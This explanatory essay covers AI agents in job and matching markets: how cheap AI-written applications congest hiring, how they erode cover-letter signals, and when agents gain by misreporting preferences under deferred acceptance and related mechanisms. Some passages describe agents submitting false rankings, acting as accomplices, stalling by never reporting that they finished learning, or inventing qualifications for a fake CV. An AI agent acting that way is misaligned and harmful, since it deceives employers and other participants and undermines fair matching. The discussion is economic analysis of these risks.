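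Agents could greatly reduce this kind of congestion. Eighteen hours is roughly 180 turnarounds of six minutes, and in the simulations the total time grew almost in proportion to the turnaround. If agents answered in a second, the same market would take about three minutes. If users took a day to think over each rejection, it would take about six months. The gain depends on whether people let their agents turn down jobs for them, and many may not want to.

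Matches become much less stable when students hold on to offers. With the seven-hour deadline and prompt answers, about 8% of students and 4% of employers could be part of a blocking pair at the end. Those shares rose to 40% and 25% when students with two consecutively ranked offers, neither from their first choice, kept both until the deadline.

### Wasted screening

*Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models two kinds of waste together: applicants send applications that nobody reads, and employers vet people who have already taken another job. The second kind is common on real platforms. The paper cites Andrey Fradkin's research on Airbnb, where only 15% of enquiries led to a booking, and a guest whose first enquiry failed was half as likely to book anything.

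In the model, a match is worth 1 to each side. An applicant pays cₐ for each application, and an employer pays cₛ to vet each applicant, who turns out to be suitable with probability β. Applicants take the first offer that comes. If each application has a chance p of producing an offer, someone who sends m of them can expect to gain

1 − e^(−mp) − cₐm.

The term e^(−mp) is the chance of getting no offer at all. Employers can't see who is still available. If a share q of applicants are, then a hire costs an employer cₛ/(βq) on average, so vetting is worthwhile only while that is less than 1. The applicants' choices determine q:

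q = (1 − e^(−mp)) / (mp).

The more offers each applicant gets, the more of them fail, because nobody can accept more than one.

The results below come from applying the formulas to a market with 80 applicants for every 100 employers, where half of the applicants are suitable for any given job. Vetting an applicant costs a tenth of what a hire is worth, and an application costs 0.0005 of what a job is worth, as it might if an agent did the work.

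| Limit on applications | Sent per applicant | Offers per applicant | Applicants who find a job | Net gain per applicant | Net gain per employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 5.0 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.8 | 98% | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 93% | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.38 |

Without a limit on applications, applicants turn down four offers in five. Each hire then brings an employer no net benefit, and about a fifth of employers give up without reading any applications. Arnosti and colleagues call such a market *screening-limited*. They prove that in these markets there is always a limit on applications that makes both sides better off, as the limit of 15 does here. The choice of limit still matters, because employers would prefer a limit of 5, which leaves a fifth of applicants without a job.

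The other possibility is an *application-limited* market, where vetting takes so little effort that every employer does it. Employers often do well in this kind of market, but applicants do badly if they outnumber the jobs, because they put so much effort into competing with each other. With 1.4 applicants per job, they get at most half of what they would get if applying and vetting took no effort. Making applications easier does not raise that maximum, since applicants respond by sending more. Limiting the number of applications can help applicants a great deal, but it may reduce what employers gain.

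This matters for the common hope that employers' agents will solve the problem by making vetting easy. In the model, easy vetting rescues employers but does much less for applicants in a slump, because there are still too few jobs. The result about easy applications assumes that applicants never run out of employers. In the market with 100 employers, an agent can apply to all of them with almost no effort, and the employers have to do the reading. The model also leaves out wage bargaining and assumes that employers learn nothing about applicants until they vet them.

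### What a tailored letter used to show

Real employers learn something from an application before they vet anyone. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains how an act can reveal ability if it is harder for less able people. If a good programmer can read a job post and write a sensible reply in two minutes, while a poor one would need an hour, mostly good programmers will reply, so a reply suggests ability. A careful letter can also show interest, because someone with time for only ten letters will write to the ten employers they like most. If an agent can write a tailored letter to every employer without any effort from the applicant, the letter no longer shows ability or interest.

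Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, a site where employers post small, one-off jobs and workers reply with a price and a short letter. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications. A language model scored each letter from 0 to 18, mostly on whether it addressed the particular job. Letters copied almost word for word from the worker's other applications got no credit for addressing the job. Galdin and Silbert also used clicks to estimate how long each worker spent on an application and which applications the employer considered.

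| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications considered per job | 12 | 17 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Average time per application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Price cut with the same effect as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |

A "better letter" here scores one standard deviation higher. The later figures for scores, time and price cuts cover only jobs posted after late March 2024.

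Before ChatGPT, letters that workers spent longer on scored higher, and the hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers were therefore right to care about letters. After ChatGPT, letter scores varied more, but a hired worker's score no longer predicted how the job would go. Letters from the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9, more than twice the old average, and among these, the ones workers spent longer on scored lower.

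Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without letters. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't make up for the lost signal by charging less. Average wages fell by 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring less able workers. The total gain from the market fell by only about 1%, so the main effect was on who got the work. The simulation is an extreme case, because employers in 2024 still put some value on a good letter.

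A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the change. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025, revised November 2026) comes closer by studying Freelancer.com's unannounced launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers on the more expensive memberships could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications to 114,000 jobs over eight months.

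Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post. Using the tool raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. The increase was largest for workers who had previously written generic letters, so the tool narrowed the gap between letters that employers had been relying on. Access to the tool may also have raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but that result did not hold up in their robustness checks.

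Across the market, the link between tailoring a letter and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, and the link between tailoring and getting the job disappeared. Even for workers who hadn't used the tool, the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 36%, so they lost part of the benefit of tailoring because other workers were using AI. Employers who had hired on the site before the tool's launch reacted more strongly than new employers did.

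Employers turned to workers' track records instead, and the link between reputation and hearing back grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in how many jobs were filled or completed. But employers can fill just as many jobs from track records and still choose less well. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, what employers could see about a worker apart from the letter, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on track records also puts people without one at a disadvantage, and they made up 84% of the workers applying in the later part of Galdin and Silbert's data.

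Freelance coding is an unusual market because employers can look up years of reviews. When graduates apply for a first job, employers may have nothing to replace the cover letter. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026) summarises two experiments by economists at Tilburg University, who gave some job seekers ChatGPT and had recruiters from large Dutch companies judge the letters. The letters improved, but the applicants' chances of getting a job did not. ChatGPT mainly polished the generic passages, while the recruiters were looking for personal motivation and clear writing.

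### Job posts can lose their value too

Job seekers also have to judge which employers are serious about hiring. The effort of writing a job post used to deter less serious ones, but AI reduces that effort too.

In the summer of 2023, a large online labour market randomly offered some of 181,962 new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Three-quarters of the job posts from employers with the offer began with the AI draft. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report that these employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing, but did not make more hires. The extra posts came from employers who were less intent on hiring, and the AI-assisted posts were more generic, so job seekers found it harder to tell which ones were worth applying to. An earlier draft of the study, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton,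 2024), counted about 107,000 additional applications to employers who had been offered AI help.

This is the best evidence here that making writing easier can add to congestion, because employers received the offer at random. It also shows how employers and job seekers can worsen congestion for each other. If more posts come from employers who aren't serious about hiring, a sensible job seeker applies to more posts, and serious employers then have more applications to read.

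### What explains the rise in applications

LinkedIn, which sells job advertisements and recruiting software, reported 45% more applications in 2025 than a year earlier. Cui and colleagues cite this figure from the New York Times and note that many people see generative AI as a main cause, but the figure alone can't show that it is. Applications per job equal the number of seekers times the applications each one sends, divided by the number of jobs. If a weak hiring market produces 10% more seekers and 10% fewer jobs, applications per job rise by 22% even if nobody changes how they apply. One-click buttons such as LinkedIn's Easy Apply, which existed before ChatGPT, also made applying much easier.

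Data from Freelancer.com allow a rough breakdown of the rise from 29 to 63 applications per coding job after ChatGPT. The site supplied the data and has an interest in high application numbers, since it sells memberships that let workers apply for more jobs. Most of the rise came from more people applying. The number of different workers rose by 46%, even though the second period was three months shorter, while the average worker sent 23% more applications. A shortage of jobs on the site explains little of the rise, since employers posted only about 4% fewer coding jobs per month. Some of the new applicants may have come because AI made it easy to write in English or take on coding work, and others because they couldn't find a job elsewhere, but the data can't distinguish between these reasons.

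The site's own writing tool accounts for only part of the increase. Workers used it for 14% of applications in the later period, and without those applications employers would still have received about 54 per job. The 14% excludes letters that workers wrote with ChatGPT and pasted in, which the site can't detect.

Cui and colleagues saw no large increase in applications after the tool's launch. They suggest that the site's limits may be one reason, since free members could apply for only 6 jobs a month and members with access to the tool could apply for about 100 or more. If so, AI writing need not flood a market that already limits applications, but we can't infer from this study what would happen on a site without limits.

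Whatever caused the rise, its effects look much like those in the market with 100 employers. Employers received 34 more applications per job but considered only 5 more. The share of jobs filled fell by about 3%, while the chance that a given application would succeed fell by 55%. Each application took less time to write, but workers together spent about 68 minutes applying for each job, compared with 43 before. These totals are approximate because the times cover only the applications Galdin and Silbert could measure, but they suggest that workers spent the time AI saved them on more applications.

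Some employers have responded with more software, such as the AI interviews in the Greenhouse poll.

### The case that agents improve matches

Agents could also improve matches by making it easier to find and judge people. Before software, job seekers missed openings they would have liked, and employers hired from the few applications they had time to read. If each employer's agent can read 50 applications properly, everyone in the market with 100 employers can send 50 and have them all read. Employers would also have better applicants to choose from. If applicants' suitability is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 10 scores 0.91 on average and the best of 50 scores 0.98. Once every seeker has applied to every employer and the agents have read every application, nobody can gain by sending more.

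The gain depends on whether the agent can recognise the best of the 50. If other agents wrote the letters, they may contain little information for judging applicants, and reading them more thoroughly won't fix that. Employers may also all pick the same few people, in which case more of their offers would fail. This is the kind of waste Arnosti and colleagues describe. An interview by a voice agent such as Anna might provide better information than a letter, at least until applicants have software that answers for them.

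An applicant's agent could also relieve congestion by finding the ten employers that suit its user best and applying only to those. Whether it does may depend on how its maker earns money. ClearPath charges for each application its rental bot sends, so it earns more when the bot sends more. Jack & Jill earns money only when an employer hires, so it has a reason to make its agent selective. But a selective agent puts its user at a disadvantage if everyone else's agent applies everywhere.

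The best experimental evidence for the optimistic view comes from *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025). Nearly half a million job seekers on an online labour market took part, and those who got help with the writing in their CVs were 8% more likely to get hired. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the help took away a valuable signal. However, their tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar mistakes that could keep employers from recognising a good worker. It did not write letters that made workers look interested in a particular job. These results are compatible with those from Freelancer.com, where employers valued tailoring but put no measurable value on generally good writing.

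We also can't tell from the 8% whether the market made more matches in total. People with help competed for the same jobs as people without it, so some of their gain may have been taken from the others, just as the one seeker who sent 100 applications left employers reading fewer applications from the other 99.

A platform could test this by giving agents to everyone in some cities or occupations and to nobody in others, then comparing whole markets. If agents mainly save effort, more openings should lead to a hire, people should stay longer in their jobs, and both sides should spend fewer hours on each match. If agents mainly add congestion, applications per hire should rise without any of those improvements, and more of employers' offers should fail. The platform would also have to record whether each job allowed one-click applications and how many people were out of work locally, since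 either could cause a surge in applications even without agents. MIT Sloan, in an article on the job-post experiment, notes that nobody has definitive data on how widely employers and job seekers use AI tools.

The Freelancer.com figures look more like congestion than better matching, because applications per hire more than doubled while the share of jobs filled or completed barely changed. But the data end in July 2024, more than a year before LinkedIn opened Hiring Assistant to all its customers. They mostly show the effects of AI helping people write applications that employers still read themselves.

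## When does it pay an agent to misreport preferences?

The methods for finding a stable matching all rely on honest rankings. Under deferred acceptance, an agent that acts for a proposer and knows what its user wants gains nothing by submitting a false ranking. An agent on the receiving side can sometimes gain, but in large markets very few participants seem able to, however much computing power their agents have. The case for honest reporting is weaker when participants on opposite sides work together or when agents are still learning, and the theorems don't cover false credentials.

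### Why proposers can rank honestly

Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved in 1981 that no proposer can get a better match from deferred acceptance by submitting a false list, whatever lists the others submit. Roth independently proved the same result in *The Economics of Matching* (1982). Because of this property, deferred acceptance is called strategy-proof for the proposing side.

An applicant risks nothing by ranking an ambitious choice first, since a rejected applicant can still propose to the next employer. A false list also can't help by changing what the other applicants do, though this is less obvious.

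The proof uses the fact that the same participants go unmatched in every stable matching. Anyone who has a job in some stable matching also has one in the applicants' best stable matching, since no applicant does worse there. Any employer that fills its job in the applicants' best stable matching also fills it in every other stable matching, since no employer does worse in those. The number of employed applicants always equals the number of filled jobs, so the same applicants are employed and the same jobs are filled in every stable matching.

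Suppose Pat could get employer E with a false list, while Pat's true list leads to something Pat likes less. Consider a market in which Pat lists only E and everyone else's list stays the same.

1. The matching that Pat got with the false list is stable in this market, because Pat has E and has listed nobody else. Pat therefore has a job in one of its stable matchings.
2. Run deferred acceptance with Pat's true list cut off just after E. Pat makes the same proposals as before, every employer down to E rejects Pat, and Pat ends up without a job. This matching is also stable if Pat lists only E, because E has someone it prefers.
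3. Pat would then have a job in one stable matching of this market and no job in another, which is impossible.

The proof for top trading cycles is shorter. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022), in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, look at one owner at a time and first carry out every trade that doesn't involve that owner, which they can do because the order of trades doesn't change the result. In the home-swapping example, Ana, Ben and Chloe trade without Dan, which leaves Dan only his own home. No trade can happen without Ana, and every chain of owners leads back to her, so she can have any of the four homes by pointing to it. Neither Dan nor Ana can change which homes are left at that point, so each can do no better than point to their favorite of those homes.

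### How employer X gains by rejecting A

The receiving side has no such guarantee. In the three-by-three example, applicants propose and honest lists match A with X, B with Y and C with Z, so every employer gets its last choice. Suppose X's agent lists only B as acceptable.

| Round | Proposals | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to X, B to Y, C to Z | X rejects A |
| 2 | A to Y | Y prefers A and rejects B |
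| 3 | B to Z | Z prefers B and rejects C |
| 4 | C to X | X rejects C |
| 5 | C to Y | Y prefers C and rejects A |
| 6 | A to Z | Z prefers A and rejects B |
| 7 | B to X | X accepts B |

The run ends with A matched to Z, B to X, and C to Y, so X has moved from its last choice to its first. Y and Z also get their first choices, although their agents reported honestly, and all three applicants get their last choices.

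X would have gained less from a smaller lie. If X lists only B and C, the run stops in round 4 because X accepts C, and everybody gets their second choice. Both results are stable under the true preferences, so nobody has a reason to undo them, and a platform couldn't detect the lie by looking for blocking pairs.

However, X took a risk. If Z had preferred B to A, Z would have rejected A in round 6. A would then have run out of employers, B would have stayed at Z, and X would have had nobody, which is worse for X than A. A short list is therefore sensible only if X's agent knows a lot about other participants' preferences.

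### No stable mechanism is strategy-proof for both sides

Roth also proved that no other stable mechanism can avoid this problem. The small market that cycled earlier shows why. Applicant A prefers X and B prefers Y, but X prefers B and Y prefers A. There are two stable matchings, A-X with B-Y and A-Y with B-X, and a stable mechanism has to choose one.

If the mechanism chooses A-X and B-Y, X can gain by listing only B. A-Y and B-X is then the only stable matching for the reported lists, so the mechanism has to choose it. If the mechanism instead chooses A-Y and B-X, A can gain in the same way by listing only X. Tossing a coin between the two matchings doesn't help, because X or A could still misreport to turn an even chance of their first choice into a certainty.

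When each participant wants only one partner, deferred acceptance lets only the side that receives proposals gain by misreporting. Roth (1985) showed that under any stable mechanism, colleges that admit several students can sometimes gain by misreporting. The same applies to employers with several openings, even if they propose.

Suppose employer X has two openings and wants to hire both candidates, A and B, but prefers A. Employer Y has one opening and prefers B. A would rather work at Y, and B would rather work at X. If X reports its preferences honestly, it makes offers to both candidates, and Y makes one to B. B chooses X, so Y makes an offer to A, who leaves X for Y. X ends up with only B. If X instead lists only A, Y hires B and never approaches A, so X gets A, the candidate it prefers.

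### How many participants could gain?

If everyone else reports honestly, a participant on the receiving side can't get anyone better than their best stable partner by misreporting. Only participants with more than one stable partner can gain, so the opportunity to gain from misreporting depends on how many of them there are.

Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson studied in 1999 whether misreporting preferences pays, using lists from the clearinghouse that fills about 20,000 jobs a year for new American doctors. Only about one applicant in a thousand would have got a different job if the other side had proposed. They thought this was partly because applicants interview at only a few hospitals, which keeps their lists short.

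Nicole Immorlica and Mohammad Mahdian proved in 2005 that when one side of a market has random lists of a fixed length, the share of participants with more than one stable partner shrinks towards zero as the market grows. Fuhito Kojima and Parag Pathak proved a similar result in 2009 for markets where one side has several places to fill, under some further conditions.

Long lists can let many more participants gain by misreporting if the two sides are exactly equal in number. With 1,000 participants on each side, complete lists and random preferences, proposers get roughly their 7th choice on average, while the receiving side gets roughly its 145th. These figures would be reversed if the other side proposed, so many participants on the receiving side could do better by misreporting. But Itai Ashlagi, Yash Kanoria and Jacob Leshno showed in 2017 that even a slight imbalance removes most of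 the difference between proposing and receiving. With one extra participant on either side, nearly everyone typically has the same partner in every stable matching.

The three-by-three example shows how an extra participant can do this. Suppose a fourth applicant, D, likes X best. X ranks D between B and C, while Y and Z rank D last. Everyone reports their preferences honestly, and applicants propose.

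D's proposal makes X reject A, which starts the same chain of rejections as X's false list did. X turns down C's proposal because it already holds D. The chain ends when B proposes to X, and X drops D for B. Y and Z also reject D, who ends up with no job, but every employer now has its first choice. X has nothing to gain from a false list, because competition among the applicants has already brought it B.

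### Does cheap computation change this?

Computer scientists already have fast methods for finding the best lie, so working it out was never the main obstacle. The large-market results count everyone who could gain by lying if they knew every preference list in the market, so better calculation can't add anyone to that number.

But agents may change the conditions behind these results. Roth and Peranson's explanation for the doctors depends on short lists, so it is weaker when an agent applies everywhere and gives its user a long one. Unequal numbers on the two sides should still limit the gains from misreporting in a large market. That is less reassuring for a town with three dental practices and three receptionists looking for work, which might look a lot like the three-by-three example.

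Agents may also have better information. X needed to know how Z ranked A and B. Few employers know that about their competitors, but a company whose agents serve most of the market might. In a market for daily shifts, an agent could also experiment by submitting a short list on Monday and returning to the full list on Tuesday if the shift stayed empty. A human manager is unlikely to search for an opportunity that only one participant in a thousand has, but software could check for every user.

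Greater computing power alone probably doesn't overturn the conclusion that few participants can gain by misreporting, but pooled information and repeated rounds might in small markets. The main results also consider one participant misreporting while everyone else is honest, so they are less informative about a market where many employers' agents shorten their lists at once. If those agents guess wrong, jobs could stay empty while applicants who would have taken them go unmatched.

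### Accomplices

Dubins and Freedman's theorem also shows that no group of proposers can misreport in a way that makes every member better off. It doesn't cover a proposer who misreports to help someone on the other side.

In the market where p3's agent wrongly ranked a1 above a3, the mistake left p3 no worse off but moved a1 from its last choice to its first. If the agent had submitted the same list on purpose, p3 would have been an accomplice of a1.

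Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, prove that an accomplice only needs to move one option up its true list to get the best result for the person it helps. If the accomplice keeps the same match, the new matching is stable under the true preferences. Everyone on the receiving side then does at least as well as before, and the other proposers bear any losses.

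In simulations with eight participants on each side and random preferences, 4.18% of the receiving side could gain by reordering their own lists. When they could choose any accomplice, 9.99% could gain without making the accomplice worse off. The 4.18% figure would probably be higher if participants could leave people off their lists, but the simulations required them to rank everyone. With 40 participants on each side and at least four possible accomplices to choose from, using an accomplice who lost nothing worked better on average than lying alone.

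An accomplice can help even more by accepting a worse match, perhaps in return for a payment. The result may then have blocking pairs, but all of them include the accomplice. People would usually have to find and persuade an accomplice, whereas a company with agents on both sides of the market could use one of its own.

*Two for One & One for All* (2022), which extends this work, also considers pairs in which both members misreport to help one of them. Hosseini, Lisowski and Pathak (2025), in *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets*, study what happens when many pairs use accomplices at once. If each pair keeps responding to the others' false lists, the process can cycle without settling. If accomplices only move options above their current match and keep the rest of their lists in order, it settles reasonably quickly. The result is then stable under the true preferences,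 and no pair can gain by changing its list again. But the market can also settle at other sets of false lists where no pair can gain by changing its own, and some of these leave blocking pairs.

### Misreporting while agents are still learning

Over many rounds, a false list can also change what other agents learn. Explore-then-commit on a platform avoids this, because the platform decides who tries what, and agents submit only one ranking that counts. Players then do best by reporting their current estimates honestly, for the same reason as in ordinary deferred acceptance.

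Centralised UCB gives agents more freedom, since their rankings in each round affect who gets to explore. Liu and colleagues prove that if one agent deviates while the others follow the UCB rule, its player's total gain over always having its best stable partner is at most order log T. The player can get a better partner than that only in an unstable matching, where at least one other player belongs to a blocking pair. That other player's agent is making the kind of mistake that corrects itself under centralised UCB.

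They leave open whether a player could beat its *worst* stable partner by much more when there are several stable matchings. The market where p1 kept losing a1 because p3's agent overrated it suggests that it could. Suppose p1's agent always ranks a3 above a2, although p1 likes a3 least:

1. When p3's mistake costs p1 its place at a1, p1 goes to a3 instead of a2.
2. Player p2 therefore stays at a2, and p3 gets a round with a1.
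3. After enough such rounds, p3's agent learns that a1 is worse than a3 and corrects its list, so p1 gets a1 back.

The number of bad rounds for p1 should grow only like log T, while p1's gain from having a1 instead of a2 grows in proportion to T. The misreport also helps p2, which gets its favourite back. Submitting a false ranking can therefore lead to some of the exploration that the UCB rule fails to produce.

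Without a platform, a deviating agent can exploit the rule that others use to avoid conflicts. Liu and colleagues construct a market in which one player occasionally proposes to an arm it doesn't want. This leads a competitor to avoid a better arm two rounds later, which gives the first player a chance to take it. If that arm is valuable enough, the gain grows in proportion to T. The trick fails when all arms rank the players alike, because a player can't influence the choices of anyone ranked above it. It can then gain at most on the order of log T.

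The method in which players take turns exploring has a more basic weakness. Nobody starts proposing until every agent has signalled that it is sure of its ranking, and Kong and Li (2024) point out in *Improved Bandits in Many-to-One Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* that a player may be better off if its agent never signals. Suppose a player values three arms at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and its best stable partner is the one worth 0.1. As long as everyone keeps rotating, the player averages 0.5 a round instead of 0.1, and the others never reach a stable matching.

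Kong and Li's new method builds the learning into deferred acceptance. Each player explores the arms still open to it and settles on one as soon as its agent is sure that arm is the best of them. If the arm later rejects the player for someone it prefers, the player starts exploring again. An agent that claims to still be learning now delays only its own player's proposals. The result of deferred acceptance doesn't depend on the order in which players propose, so the delay can't improve the player's final match. However, the new method has a much higher regret bound. With 20 players and 20 arms with one place each, it is 400 times the old bound, ignoring constants and using the same gap for both.

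The theorem covers only the final match, so an agent may still gain by never reporting that it has finished learning. Suppose that if a player settled on its favourite arm, this would start a chain of rejections that ended with the player losing that arm. If the player's agent keeps reporting that it is still learning, the chain never starts, and the player can keep visiting the arm every few rounds. The player may earn more from those visits than from its final match.

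All these guarantees also assume that only one player deviates and that the arms are honest. If employers are strategic too, Roth's impossibility result still applies once everyone has learned their preferences. Before then, a dishonest employer is harder to detect, because if X turns A away, X's agent could be lying, mistaken or trying out someone else, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Mirfakhar and colleagues let an employer leave a job empty for a round to correct an early hiring mistake. An employer could use the same option to reject a suitable applicant and wait for a better one, as X did. Their methods without a coordinator are incentive compatible when there is only one stable matching, but not in general when there are several. They use "incentive compatible" to mean that a side which follows the method reaches its best stable matching. This is weaker than strategy-proofness,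 because a participant might still gain by deviating along the way.

### Why people misreport when honesty is best

Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found clear field evidence that people misreport even under applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. They studied admissions to graduate psychology programmes in Israel, where applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. The scholarship came with no conditions, so applicants had no good reason to prefer the place without it. Yet roughly a fifth of the applicants whose lists could be checked for this either ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one.

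Weaker applicants did this more often. They may have thought that asking for money would hurt their chances of admission, or they may have wanted to avoid disappointment. Many of them probably lost nothing, since they were unlikely to win the scholarship anyway. But an applicant who underestimated their chances could have missed out on a scholarship.

It may also be hard to see from the usual description of deferred acceptance that honesty is best. Gonczarowski and colleagues offer another description, which gives the same result:

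1. Leave out one applicant and run deferred acceptance with the employers proposing.
2. The applicant's *menu* consists of every employer that would prefer this applicant to whoever it got in that run.
3. The applicant gets the employer they ranked highest on the menu.

With honest lists in the three-by-three example, the run without A matches B with Y and C with Z, and leaves X with nobody. All three employers would prefer A to that result, so A can choose any of them and gets X. If X lists only B, the run without A matches B with Z and C with Y. Only Z would then prefer A, so A gets Z whatever list A's agent submits. A's menu of available employers depends entirely on other people's reports, and A only has to choose from it honestly.

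An agent could follow this rule without the worries that lead people to break it, but experiments have not yet established how reliably language models do so. The agent also needs its user to be honest with it. If a job seeker never mentions the job they want most because they think it is out of reach, the agent will submit a false list even if it accurately passes on everything they said.

### False rankings and false credentials

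The theorems about proposers assume that the employers' rankings are fixed. They show that an applicant can't gain by lying about which employers they prefer, but they don't rule out gaining by lying about a degree to get a higher ranking.

In the version of the three-by-three example where B ranks X first, then Y, then Z, honest reports match B with X and A with Y. No ranking A's agent could submit would get A the job at X, because X prefers B. But if the agent invents a qualification that moves A to the top of X's ranking, A gets X and B drops to Y. Deferred acceptance is still strategy-proof here, since A's best ranking is the honest one with or without the invented qualification. Agents that can easily write a convincing fake CV could therefore do a lot of damage even in a market where nobody has a reason to submit a false ranking.

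Claims about interest can also work like credentials. In a clearinghouse, only the submitted list counts, but in ordinary hiring an employer may prefer a candidate who says the job is their first choice. Similarly, the psychology programme that Roth and Xing observed made early offers to candidates who had promised to accept. Candidates can make that promise to several employers themselves, or to all of them through an agent.

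Employers can also change how applicants rank them. Hosseini and colleagues mention work by John Hatfield, Fuhito Kojima and Yusuke Narita on schools that discourage students they don't want. For example, a private school that must cap tuition for low-income students could charge more for its dormitories or require expensive uniforms. Under any stable mechanism, a school can sometimes benefit from making itself less attractive, although this incentive disappears in large markets. An employer's agent could do something similar by describing a job differently to different applicants.

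## What have experiments with language-model agents found?

People often misreport their preferences under deferred acceptance, even as proposers, who can't gain by it. Language-model agents seem to do this much less. In one set of experiments, they submitted their true rankings about 95% of the time, and most of the markets ended in a stable matching. Agents did worse when they had to find partners by talking to each other. In a simulated shopping market, agents tended to buy from whichever business made the first offer. These experiments are weaker evidence about learning, because the agents mostly got their preferences from the prompt.

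### Ten agents and seven sets of rules

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran markets with five proposing agents and five receiving agents. They gave every agent the rules and all ten agents' preferences.

Agents had to reach a match by talking in two kinds of market. In the first, software paired every proposer with a random receiver in each round. The proposer could chat, apply or end the conversation, and the receiver could accept or reject an application. In the second, proposers chose whom to talk to, so several could approach the same receiver at once. Talks ended when everyone had a match, or after 30 rounds.

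In the other five kinds of market, each proposer submitted one ranking, and a program worked out the matching. The table lists the five mechanisms. A matching is *efficient* here if no other matching would give one proposer a better partner without giving another proposer a worse one.

| Mechanism | How it works | Stable if proposers are honest | Efficient if proposers are honest | Proposers can gain by misreporting |
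|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Receivers hold their best proposal so far | Always | Not always | No |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Reruns deferred acceptance without proposals that only hurt other proposers | Not always | Always | Sometimes |
| Boston mechanism | Receivers accept the best proposal in each round for good | Not always | Always | Yes |
| Random serial dictatorship | Proposers pick from what is left, in random order | Not always | Always | No |
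| Top trading cycles | Proposers trade the places where they have top priority | Not always | Always | No |

In the market where p3's agent wrongly ranked a1 first, p3's proposal to a1 didn't help p3, but it kept p1 and p2 from getting their first choices. The efficiency-adjusted version removes a1 from p3's list and runs deferred acceptance again, so p1 and p2 get their first choices and p3 still gets a3. However, a1 prefers p3 to p1, and p3's submitted list ranks a1 above a3, so p3 and a1 are a blocking pair by that list.

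Under the Boston mechanism, a proposer who ranks a popular receiver first and is rejected may find that their second choice has already accepted someone else. A proposer can therefore do better by ranking a safer option first.

Hoshino and colleagues described the markets to the agents as job markets, high-school admissions or nursery places, and used five sets of preferences. They tested GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning switched off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each combination of rules, wording, preferences and model 100 times, for a total of 21,000 runs.

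### Negotiation was less reliable than a platform

Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every combination. Negotiation with random partners never did so in more than 60% of runs. When proposers chose whom to talk to, the share was usually below 70%, but it reached 99% or 100% in three combinations. Agents can sometimes find a stable matching without a platform, but their success depended heavily on the preferences.

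The results for efficiency were similar. Random serial dictatorship was efficient in at least 99% of runs, and negotiation with random partners in at most 46%. With GPT-5.2 and one set of preferences, agents that chose their partners reached an efficient matching in 88% of runs on average. In some of those cases they did better than agents using top trading cycles or the efficiency-adjusted version, because misreporting made those mechanisms less efficient.

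Part of deferred acceptance's advantage comes from the experiment's design. The program always ran the procedure correctly, so only a false preference list could make the result unstable. Agents that negotiated had to decide whom to approach, when to apply and which offers to turn down. With random pairing, a proposer had only a one in five chance of meeting its favourite in any round, so it may have settled for someone else instead of waiting.

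Still, people have done better at a similar task. The UCLA students who bargained freely in markets with eight people on each side reached a stable matching 88% of the time, and they also knew everyone's preferences. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students could keep switching partners until offers stopped, while the agents' talks ended once everyone had a match. But it gives little support to the idea that language-model agents could replace a fixed protocol by negotiating, at least with these two models.

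### Truth-telling by agents and people

Hoshino and colleagues compared the agents' truth-telling with results from earlier experiments on people.

| Mechanism | Honest lists from agents | Honest lists from people |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 95% | about 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | 87% | about 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another |

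The first two rows are the fairest comparison. They use two sets of preferences from an experiment by Claudia Cerrone, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Onur Kesten, and the agents read the same explanations of the two mechanisms as the people had. The human rate for deferred acceptance ranges from about 30% to 72% across experiments, below the agents' 95%.

People were more honest under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance than under the ordinary version, although only the ordinary version guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. Language-model agents were more honest under the ordinary version, as the theory would predict.

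Under the Boston mechanism, agents often submitted false lists, and those that did tended to get better partners. This is good evidence that they weren't simply copying the ranking in their prompt. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, misreporting often left an agent worse off. The agents seem to have looked for ways to gain from misreporting in both cases, but they found them reliably only under the Boston mechanism, which has simpler rules.

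If 95% of lists are honest and agents misreport independently of each other, all five lists will be honest in only about 77% of runs. More runs than that ended in a stable matching, so some false lists must have been harmless. With 100 proposers, the same rate would produce about five false lists per run, and an experiment with ten agents can't show how much damage those would do.

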